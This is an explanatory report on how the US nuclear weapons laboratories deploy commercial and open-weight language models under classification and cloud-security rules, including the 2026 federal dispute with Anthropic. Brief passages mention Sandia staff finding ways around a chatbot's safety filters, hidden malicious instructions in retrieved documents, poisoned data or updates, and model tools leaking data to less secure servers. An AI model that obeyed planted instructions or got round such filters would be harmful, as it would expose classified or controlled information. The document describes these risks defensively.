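# Commercial generative AI assistants at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

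## The laboratories and the rules on what information staff may give an AI system

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons. It oversees three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has its main sites in both states. Since 2024 the laboratories have given staff access to commercial language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Public chatbots send users' questions to a company's servers, and many laboratory staff work with information that they may not send there. Whether staff may ask a model a question therefore depends on the information in the question and on where the model runs.

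The assistants are general-purpose language models that staff use through a chat window, a coding tool or a programming interface. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train them and sell much the same products to banks and law firms. They can draft emails, summarize reports and write programs, whereas the machine-learning models that laboratory scientists build themselves usually do one technical job. The main deployments are SandiaAI Chat, a private copy of ChatGPT at Sandia; Claude for Enterprise at Livermore; and an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos.

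The government owns the laboratories, but contractors run them day to day. NNSA's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and had fallen by 236 by the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The management and operating contractors that run NNSA's sites employ about 70,000 people, roughly forty for every federal employee.

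The three laboratories account for about 42,000 of them. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the contractors in the table. The staff numbers come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) and Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026). These three sources count students and outside contractors in slightly different ways.

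| Laboratory | Operating contractor | Parent organizations | Staff, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University | 16,487, plus 1,378 contractors |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel National, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | 9,340, plus 417 contractors |
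| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell International | 16,320 |

Some of these people do not work on weapons. Of Sandia's $5.8 billion in funding that year, about $3.4 billion was for weapons, and about $1.6 billion came from outside DOE. Staff at the same laboratory, sometimes at the same desk, handle both public material and material that could help another country build a nuclear weapon.

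### From public information to Restricted Data

At the open end are published papers, press releases and other information that no law or policy restricts.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The governing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), covers information that agencies hold and information that contractors create or hold for the government. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* divides CUI into CUI Basic, which agencies protect with one uniform set of controls, and CUI Specified, for which the underlying law sets its own controls.

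Controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes export-controlled technical drawings and unclassified controlled nuclear information, a category that Congress created in section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* lists three parts of that category: the design of nuclear production or utilization facilities, the security measures that protect those facilities and their material, and weapon information that was once Restricted Data. Weapon information can therefore be declassified and still be withheld from the public.

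Classified information has two separate legal bases. Most of the government classifies information under a presidential order, Executive Order 13526, and calls it National Security Information. Nuclear weapon information falls under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data (42 U.S.C. § 2014) as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

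Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone creates it, because the Act's definition covers "all data" on the subjects it lists. Under the executive order, by contrast, an official first has to determine that a piece of information needs protection. Under DOE's implementing regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides otherwise. A physicist who works out a new property of a weapon therefore cannot email it to a friend on the ground that nobody has ruled on it yet.

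All atomic-energy information within the Manhattan Project was "born classified", according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, and people gave little thought to principles for releasing any of it until the Second World War was nearly over. Congress then kept the project's strict controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Quist says introduced the term Restricted Data.

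The presumption can be rebutted. Before confirming that new information is Restricted Data, the director must consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need to classify, the director must not classify the information. Under Part 1045, detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data, while basic physics, chemistry and mathematics are presumed to be unclassified.

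The regulation's rules apply to "matter", which includes electronic information "at rest or in transit". A prompt (the text a user types), the model's answer and the server's log of both are therefore matter. If any of them contains Restricted Data, it needs the same protection as a paper report containing such data.

The regulation's future is a little uncertain. The Department of Energy's May 2026 rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the department renewed it. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending then, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 expired, its procedures would go with it, but the definition of Restricted Data would remain because it is in the Act.

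### What FedRAMP and an authorization to operate certify

Before staff can put anything beyond public information into a commercial cloud assistant, the tool normally needs two approvals.

Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, a cloud provider shows that its service meets a standard set of security controls, and federal agencies can then rely on that result instead of each repeating the work. The levels reflect how much damage a breach would do, and FedRAMP High is the strictest. FedRAMP covers only unclassified data, so a service approved at any level still may not receive a weapon design. Approval also does not show that a particular customer has set the service up safely or that a particular agency has agreed to use it.

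A company can also sell a laboratory a product that is not yet approved for its most sensitive uses. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reports that when Anthropic announced Claude for all of Livermore's staff, the FedRAMP High version was not yet available. Staff could use Claude, but not yet for unclassified data that required FedRAMP High.

The general CUI rule sets the baseline for CUI Basic at a "moderate" confidentiality level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), an agency may apply a higher level only internally or by agreement with the other party. A laboratory that waits for FedRAMP High before allowing CUI Basic in a tool exceeds that baseline.

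An authorization to operate covers one computer system, in the configuration that staff will use and with the kinds of data they will enter. A government official reviews the evidence and formally accepts the remaining risk. At Sandia, the contractor's security manager compiled a record of all the tests on the new chatbot and presented it to the authorization official at the Sandia Field Office, NNSA's office at the laboratory. The official gave approval within two weeks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*.

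Accepting a risk does not remove it. Sandia's cybersecurity team found a few ways around the chatbot's safety filters and reported them to Microsoft, which hosts the model. FedRAMP High and an authorization to operate also do not cover the accuracy of answers, so an assistant with both can still invent a reference or get a unit conversion wrong.

A model that runs on a laboratory's own computers uses no outside cloud service, so FedRAMP does not apply. The computers still need their own authorization, and the laboratory must also approve the model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide for users of its computing center tells them to find out who developed a model, what data it was trained on and whether its files could run hidden code. DOE guidance bars products of the Chinese company DeepSeek from DOE equipment, including model weights that anyone can download and run offline. Staff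 who host a model themselves must also keep checking whether the laboratory has revoked its approval of the model.

### Four documents, sorted

A Livermore engineer might want an AI assistant to summarize a published paper, an export-controlled drawing, an invoice containing personal data, and a note on weapon design.

The engineer can put the published paper into any assistant that the laboratory allows, and the classification rules would not keep it out of a public chatbot either. However, the engineer's question about the paper might break those rules. Published literature sometimes contains information that is still classified, and Part 1045 forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on it. Asking for a summary is harmless, but if someone who knows the true figure asks the assistant to correct the paper's estimate on page six, the request could reveal more than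 the paper does.

The drawing is controlled unclassified information (CUI), so staff may enter it only into a system authorized for CUI, which rules out public chatbots. They could use a private instance, meaning a copy of a commercial model service in the laboratory's own cloud account, if its authorization also covers export-controlled data. At Livermore the likely choice is LivAI, the laboratory's managed gateway to commercial models, which accepts CUI. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so the laboratory has to know who can access the servers.

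The LivAI terms in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide exclude personally identifiable information as well as classified data. Personal data is commonly controlled unclassified information (CUI), so a tool can be approved for CUI in general but not for personal data. Staff working with a document that contains personal details can delete them first or find a system authorized to handle them. Because a CUI label doesn't settle whether a document may be entered into a particular tool, staff need to read that tool's terms.

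A weapon design note that contains Restricted Data belongs only on a system authorized for classified information of that level and category. Livermore hosts downloadable models in separate zones of its computing center, and each model may process data up to the classification its zone supports. An engineer who is unsure whether a note is classified can't paste it into an unclassified assistant to find out. Until a trained classifier has reviewed the note, its author has to protect it at the highest classification level it might contain.

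### When unclassified facts add up to a classified one

Combining documents sometimes changes their category, which this sorting does not account for. Part 1045 recognizes two ways this can happen.

In classification by association, combining two or more unclassified facts in a specific way produces a classified statement. The presence of a given material at a named DOE site is usually unclassified. In a hypothetical case, reviewers have cleared one file recording that a site holds a certain metal and another recording that the site makes a part for a certain warhead. A sentence that combines the two to conclude that the warhead contains the metal may describe the weapon's design.

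Under classification by compilation, a large number of similar, unclassified items may together deserve classification because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness". For example, ten years of routine test reports on a component, in date order, could show how often it fails, even if a single report reveals nothing.

Associations and compilations also follow different procedures. A Restricted Data derivative classifier, someone specially trained to apply existing guidance, may classify an association, but may classify a compilation only if a written guide already covers it. Otherwise, the director of the Office of Classification makes the decision on Restricted Data. In a document with paragraph-by-paragraph markings, each part of an association carries the classification of the whole. A document classified by compilation never has such markings, presumably because no single paragraph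 contains the classified information. In either case, software that searches the underlying files for classified markings would find none, because every file was unclassified when it went in.

Many assistants can now search a store of documents as well as answer from what they learned in training. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software indexes the files, finds the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which writes a single answer. The tool thus selects and arranges information, and a large enough store makes the result complete. An analyst might have needed weeks to pull the same facts out of several thousand files, and might have noticed during that time that the result was becoming sensitive. The tool takes seconds, and the person using it may have meant to ask only a routine question.

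By the time that person reads the answer, it may already be in several places. Livermore's guide lists the points at which a retrieval system can expose data: the pipeline that takes in documents, the numerical representations it makes of them, the stored index, the passages sent to the model, and the logs. If the combined answer is Restricted Data, an unclassified system now holds classified matter. The index could conceivably qualify as a compilation even before anyone queries it. The guide describes two threats in detail, malicious instructions hidden in documents and deliberately corrupted data, but compilation can happen without either.

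Ordinary search engines long ago created the risk that combining unclassified facts would reveal something classified. Most such combinations stay unclassified, however, and the regulation provides only that a compilation may merit classification. A laboratory can reduce the risk by limiting each index to one project's files, or by putting any tool that searches across weapon programs on a classified network, where an answer that unexpectedly proved to be classified would at least appear on a suitable system.

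Human review is harder to scale. Derivative classifiers may rule only within their areas of expertise, and an answer drawn from many programs can fall outside any one classifier's area. If no existing guidance fits, Part 1045 gives the director 30 days to check whether the information is already classified and 90 days to report a new determination. In the meantime, staff must protect the answer as at least Secret Restricted Data, even if every source file was unclassified.

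## Assistants on unclassified networks, and the 2026 order against Anthropic

The laboratories have brought commercial assistants onto their unclassified networks in three ways. Sandia runs a private instance of ChatGPT in its own cloud account and keeps the prompts itself. Livermore bought Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise, which sends users' prompts to the company. Livermore also runs LivAI, a gateway that gives staff access to commercial models under the laboratory's own rules. These arrangements largely determine who can read an employee's prompts and what the employee may include in them. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, regardless of how it was deployed.

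### SandiaAI Chat: a private instance

Sandia's project began in late October 2023 with a team from across the laboratory that met twice a week. The team set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in Sandia's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rather than buy a corporate license. Sandia says that only it has access to the questions and answers, and that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives them. The model does not learn from earlier questions, so one employee's prompt can't resurface in a colleague's answer.

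In Microsoft's *Sandia saves employees countless hours a month* (2025), Sandia's chief information officer, John Zepper, describes giving staff "a snapshot of each new model released", with no connection to a public model. Microsoft adds that sensitive data never leaves Sandia's control. The servers are Microsoft's, so that control comes from account settings, access rights and contract terms. This was enough for Sandia to let staff ask sensitive unclassified questions, but they still may not ask classified ones.

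Sandia says development took 27 business days, followed by six months of testing and a release in early May 2024. Some of the testing presumably overlapped with development, since late October to early May is little more than six months in all. Testing took far longer than writing the software or getting federal approval, which took two weeks. A directive from the top of the laboratory let the developers work on the project full-time, and the team could build on earlier work to get Microsoft's cloud services accepted at Sandia. A laboratory without those advantages would probably take longer.

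Neither Sandia's developers nor Microsoft's knew how much demand to expect, so the team ran four series of tests in which growing numbers of people submitted the same questions at once. It continued until it was satisfied that every component could handle 20,000 potential users. Microsoft also limits how many questions Sandia can send at a time and how long the answers can be. The developers added delays shorter than an eyeblink to spread out the requests and stay under the cap, which kept new users from seeing an error message.

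Azure's filters screen requests as they come in, and a separate monitor checks for abuse afterwards. Reviewers can read flagged prompts, so it matters for privacy who they are. Sandia's own IT staff do the reviews, and they had found only false alarms when Sandia published its account.

At first staff could only type or paste text. Sandia's developers were working on file upload, which Zepper still described as a future feature in June 2025. Uploading makes the data rules harder to follow, because an employee who uploads a year of expense reports (Sandia's own example) may not know everything the files contain.

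### Claude for Enterprise: a vendor's service

Livermore moved faster by buying a finished product. After a pilot, about 3,200 scientists and operations staff tried Claude at a laboratory event in March 2025. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Livermore was extending Claude for Enterprise to the whole laboratory, about 10,000 people. A single query can include hundreds of documents or a program of more than 100,000 lines.

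The enterprise version lets staff log in with their laboratory identity (single sign-on), lets administrators give different groups different permissions, and records activity in an audit log. Anthropic also lists end-to-end encryption. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the service must decrypt it before the model can answer, because the model needs readable text. Customers of this kind of service therefore rely on the vendor's security and on the contract's terms for storing and deleting prompts. Sandia relies on Microsoft in a similar way for its servers, but keeps the records of what staff asked in its own account.

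Anthropic's announcement said Claude would help staff share insights across teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects". Claude was limited to unclassified data, even in the FedRAMP High version, which FedScoop described as still to come. The phrase is accurate only if it describes the staff, since a physicist who spends mornings on a classified project could use Claude for unclassified work in the afternoon. The announcement presented sharing insights between the two kinds of project as a benefit, but such sharing is a concern under the classification rules because it risks classification by association.

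In June 2025, a month before Livermore's expansion, two agencies authorized Claude for FedRAMP High workloads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit described below. The report that approval was pending can also be true, because FedRAMP approves a cloud service and the same model can run on several services. The June approval probably covered Claude on another company's government cloud, while Livermore was waiting for approval of Anthropic's own service.

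### LivAI: a gateway to commercial models

LivAI lets staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory call commercial models from their own programs, and a related website, LivChat, offers some of those models in a chat window, along with some of the laboratory's own data. The laboratory's user guide lists OpenAI as one supplier. The laboratory checks which models meet its policies and tracks each person's use, so a researcher building a model into a program does not have to negotiate with a vendor or investigate its security.

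LivAI accepts controlled unclassified information (CUI), though not personal data, so staff can put more into it than they could into Claude for Enterprise at its launch. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a presentation by a member of Livermore's computing center, states that all the models behind the gateway have FedRAMP High approval. Prompts still leave the laboratory for a commercial cloud, but they go only to services that the laboratory has vetted.

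Livermore provides each user with $500 a year of model use, and projects can ask for more. The cap mostly affects automated work, because vendors usually charge for programming access by the amount of text processed. A script that sends thousands of long documents to a model could spend $500 quickly, while a person asking a few questions a day would be unlikely to spend that much in a year.

A gateway also makes it easier to change suppliers. If a model becomes unavailable, the laboratory can send requests to another, although programs tuned to the first model may behave differently. FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* reports that the dispute with Anthropic led DOE to decide to offer more models in Joulix, its own suite of AI tools. By July 2026, Joulix had Claude and Google's Gemini and was due to add OpenAI's models.

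### Grok and the OneGov prices

Livermore has also piloted Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for federal agencies to get Claude for $1 per agency and Grok for 42 cents through a program called OneGov. The companies hoped that low prices would lead to wide adoption, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. A pilot at such a price is weak evidence of how much a laboratory values the product. But Livermore's expansion of Claude came a month before Anthropic's OneGov deal, so the deal can't explain it.

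The advocacy group Public Citizen has objected to federal use of Grok. According to FedScoop, such groups are concerned about Grok's reported tendency to produce biased and inaccurate output. The Department of Agriculture, however, backed xAI's effort to get FedRAMP High approval. DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in July 2026 that the department would probably not add Grok to Joulix. Her stated reason was that few employees had asked for it.

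### The order of February 27, 2026

The dispute that reached Livermore began at the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which have little to do with summarizing reports or writing code at a laboratory.

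On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump and then Hegseth announced separate measures on social media.

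The president directed every federal agency, including DOE and therefore NNSA, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. As worded, Hegseth's ban could also have affected the laboratories, because some of the companies that own their operating contractors also work for the Pentagon.

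Press accounts differ on how long agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, reported for the Associated Press that most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon got six months. Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, also gave the six months to the Pentagon, while a Reuters story on KSL, *Trump says he is directing federal agencies to cease use of Anthropic*, extended them to other agencies that used the products. The order, which Ma quotes, allows a "Six Month phase out period for Agencies like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products "at various levels". The plural "Agencies" supports Reuters' account. DOE was already using Claude, so it could reasonably claim the six months, which would have ended on August 27.

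Many agencies acted before working this out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov deal and removed the company from its main purchasing schedule. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NNSA told its teams in early March to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. NNSA was milder in public, where a spokesperson said that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as reported by Salem (2026) in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

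### The two sides' cases, and two courts' answers

The government held that the military should decide, within the law, how to use the tools it buys, and that no supplier should have a veto. Its officials also argued that Anthropic had become a security risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to Michael, the company had suggested in a December meeting that the Pentagon call it in real time to seek exceptions to its restrictions, and one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. At a March hearing, government lawyers said the company could in theory endanger national security through an update, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

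Anthropic replied that its two restrictions reflected what its models could safely do. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and it thought existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and had told it that the company had no objection to the operation. Anthropic also presented evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. It sued on March 9, arguing that the government was punishing it for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

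A customer with a private instance of a model has some protection if the vendor changes or withdraws the product, but a presidential order binds an agency wherever the model runs. The 2026 order against Anthropic did not affect Sandia's chatbot because it ran OpenAI's models.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, suspended the measures while the case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from enforcing the president's directive and from keeping in place any instruction to employees or contractors that carried it out. Lin delayed the order's effect by seven days, so NNSA's pause lost its legal force in early April. Agencies could still drop Claude for any lawful reason they would have had before February 27.

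Lin's final ruling came on August 27, the day the six months would have ended. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and instead cited the risk of a "poisoned" update. Lin doubted that this fear was sincere, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk. The agencies argued that they were merely choosing among optional AI products. Lin rejected that argument for eight agencies, including DOE, but ruled in favor of five others, including NASA, because Anthropic had not shown that their actions were final. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the ruling permanently bars enforcement.

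A second court, unlike the first, ruled for the Pentagon. The department had also labeled Anthropic a risk under a separate procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to that label go to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the free-speech and due-process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

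The two courts disagree about much the same conduct, though they ruled on different legal instruments. The appeals court's reasoning is strongest for military operations, where a refusal could matter most, but it does little to justify an order that also covered housing regulators and laboratory programmers.

### Did Livermore's staff lose Claude?

The public record does not show whether Livermore's staff lost access to Claude or, if they did, when it was restored. The best evidence of an interruption is NNSA's instruction to pause work, since NNSA funds much of what Livermore does. But the instruction does not show that anyone at the laboratory switched off 10,000 accounts. Lin based the ruling against DOE on the department's orders and made no finding about what happened at Livermore.

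Evidence from the summer suggests continued use. Zimmer told FedScoop in July that DOE had been "grandfathered in" because it bought Claude in 2024, and so had "some time to keep working with it". DOE's inventory of AI uses listed Livermore as piloting Claude for coding, but such a pilot is much smaller than a chat assistant for the entire laboratory, and an inventory entry can be months old. Livermore's staff may have kept Claude throughout, or they may have lost it for about a month in the spring. Some may have kept the coding tool but lost the chat assistant.

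An export-control suspension also affected Anthropic's top models in June 2026, but by September 9 the company was offering the Fable 5.1 model on its government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

Officials were still contradicting each other that month. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", and that Michael posted a day later that the company was still a designated risk. After the September 25 decision, Lin's ruling remained in effect and Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the Washington court ruled, so it could now resume.

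The president's order therefore no longer prevents DOE from providing Claude to the laboratories. However, the surviving supply chain risk designation restricts defense contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the weapons laboratories also take on projects for agencies other than DOE. A Livermore programmer might be allowed to use Claude on a DOE project but not on one that the Pentagon pays for.

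## Language models on classified networks

Classified networks have no connection to the internet, so they can't reach the company servers where commercial assistants normally run. Staff can therefore use a language model for classified work only if the model runs inside the classified network.

A laboratory can run a language model on a classified network in three ways. Los Alamos had OpenAI install a closed model on a government supercomputer. OpenAI does not publish that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Livermore downloads open-weight models, which anyone can obtain, and runs them itself. NNSA has opened a cloud for classified data with Amazon Web Services, although neither has confirmed that any commercial assistant runs there.

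Different rules apply to language models on classified networks. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets policy for the department's AI tools but excludes models that form part of a national security system. Those models remain under the department's existing security rules.

### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

In January 2025 Los Alamos announced an agreement with OpenAI to install one of the company's o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer it had inaugurated the year before. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said that OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the deployment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the plan from the start was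 to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia.

OpenAI's representatives arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 account of a visit to the laboratory. The precautions protected the company as well as the government, because anyone who copied the weights could run o3 without using OpenAI's servers or following its rules.

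The date of Venado's move to the secure network is less clear. Vox reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before Los Alamos moved Venado in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), announcing the launch on August 28, said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". Either way, o3 was running on a classified network by the end of August.

Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine a conventional processor with a graphics processor of the kind that runs AI models. Another 920 superchips have only conventional processors. At the launch, Los Alamos described Venado as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Vox puts its speed at about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations a second. That figure must refer to the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, because a machine that fast on the standard ranking test would have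 come first. OpenAI has not published o3's size, so outsiders can't work out how much of Venado the model occupies.

Staff at the three laboratories type their questions on desktop computers, much as they would with ChatGPT at home. Los Alamos said that Venado would support research on how plutonium ages and on guardrails against biological threats. These are uses of the whole machine, and some may not involve o3. The laboratory's computing director is referring to physics simulation when he describes blowing up a virtual weapon "1000 different ways", and supercomputers ran such simulations long before language models existed.

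Vox reports that the results of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests are now training data for AI. That may be true of models that Los Alamos builds itself, but neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has announced retraining o3 on weapons data. Without such retraining, o3 can draw on classified information only when a user types it in or connected software retrieves it. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on tapes that are not connected to any accessible network.

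The move cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. That is one reason Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected both in summer 2026. In mid-July, NNSA (2026) was still presenting plans for Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

No public announcement names a successor to o3 on Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) and *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) refer only to "advanced reasoning models" on the machine. The plural could mean that OpenAI has added a newer model, or it could be loose wording. An April 2026 slide by Westlund on the tools available to Livermore's computing users still includes o3, which is weak evidence that the model was in service then. If it still is,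 staff doing classified work on Venado have a model that reached Los Alamos in May 2025 and is well behind what OpenAI now sells to the public.

### LLamaMe: open-weight models at Livermore

Livermore had a language model on its classified network before Los Alamos launched o3. Livermore's computing center runs a service called LLamaMe, a pun on Meta's Llama models and the Spanish for "call me". *LLamaMe (LLM) API* (Venezuela, 2025) dates the service's limited release on two unclassified networks to September 2024. According to *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (Venezuela, 2025), it has been generally available on all three of the center's networks, including the classified one, since April 2025.

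The table is based on documentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Context length is the amount of text a model can handle at once, measured in tokens of roughly three-quarters of a word. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters (weights).

| Network zone | Models | Context length (tokens) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration Zone (unclassified) | Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b | 64,000 | 2 Nvidia A100, 80 GB each |
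| Restricted Zone (unclassified) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1 Nvidia A100, 40 GB |
| Restricted Zone (unclassified) | Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral 22B, Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b | 32,768 for the first two, 128,000 for Scout | 16 AMD MI250, 120 GB each |
| Secure Compute Facility (classified) | Llama 3.3 70B | 110,000 | 4 Nvidia H100, 80 GB each |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's notice of the service's version 2.0 lists twice as many A100s in both unclassified zones. One of the models is gpt-oss-120b, which Livermore could download because OpenAI publishes its weights.

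The processor counts follow from the size of the models. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, too much for one 80 GB processor. Two processors provide 160 GB, which leaves 20 GB for the intermediate results that the software stores for every token in a conversation. Based on Llama's published design, these take about a third of a megabyte per token, so even one user's 64,000-token conversation needs about 21 GB, slightly more than the space left.

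One way around this is to store the weights less precisely. Livermore's early version of Llama 70B used 4 bits per parameter, which shrinks the weights to 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The classified zone's four processors have more memory, 320 GB in total, which is enough for the full 16-bit weights and about five simultaneous conversations of 110,000 tokens each.

Staff reach the models through an access key, which they request from an internal website. They must renew it every 30 days, so a key left in an abandoned script soon stops working. The default limit is 20 requests a minute, up from 10 in March 2025. That is enough for a person asking questions, but a script sending 100,000 documents one at a time would take about three and a half days. LLamaMe is free for users, whereas LivAI, Livermore's gateway to commercial models, has a yearly spending cap.

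The service also uses the same programming interface as OpenAI's products. Livermore's sample program calls OpenAI's software library and gives it a Livermore address. A programmer can therefore develop a tool with a commercial model on the unclassified side and move it to the classified side with few changes, though the answers may get worse.

### Adding documents to the model

Livermore staff can get answers drawn from their own documents through a website called RAGged LLaMa, which uses retrieval-augmented generation. The site is a customized copy of Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface that can run offline. After a user logs in and uploads files, a program called Docling extracts the text, including text in scanned pages. The system splits the text into chunks, converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in a database.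 When the user asks a question, the system looks for the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and passes them to the model.

The user's choice of model affects security. With LLamaMe, the passages stay on the computing center's network, but the same website can also connect to LivAI, which sends them to a commercial cloud. According to Westlund, Livermore offered RAGged LLaMa only in limited form, project by project, as of April 2026. That limit lowers the risk of classification by compilation.

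### Checks before a download, and the DeepSeek ban

Staff who need a model that LLamaMe doesn't offer can run their own on the center's computers, but they must vet it themselves. Under the guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they first write down the model's purpose, who will use it, what data will go into it and what other systems it will connect to. They also record the exact version and where they got it, because approval of one release is little evidence that the next is acceptable. Whenever an answer is unclear, they must stop and ask their information system security officer.

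Livermore next checks the country of origin and then the file format, since some formats can carry instructions that the computer executes when it loads the model. It rates safetensors files as low risk. GGUF files need inspection because they contain material that the loading software interprets, and PyTorch's .pt files are high risk because opening one can run hidden code.

A model can fail the training-data check if its developer trained it on the output of a banned model, so even a chatbot from an American university could fail if it learned from DeepSeek's answers. Staff must also read the license, which may forbid certain uses or changes, and keep a copy of it.

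Connected tools get a separate review. Models search files and run commands through other software, often using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Livermore warns that each tool runs on its own server, which may be in a different place from the model. A model on a secure machine could therefore pass information to a tool on a less secure one. The guide calls for read-only access by default, short-lived credentials and a person's approval before any destructive action.

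DeepSeek's country of origin disqualifies it. The Department of Energy's ban on DeepSeek products, including downloadable weights, extends to equipment that others buy with department money or connect to department networks, according to the University of Idaho's *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (2025). To comply, the memo restricted access to DeepSeek across the university's networks.

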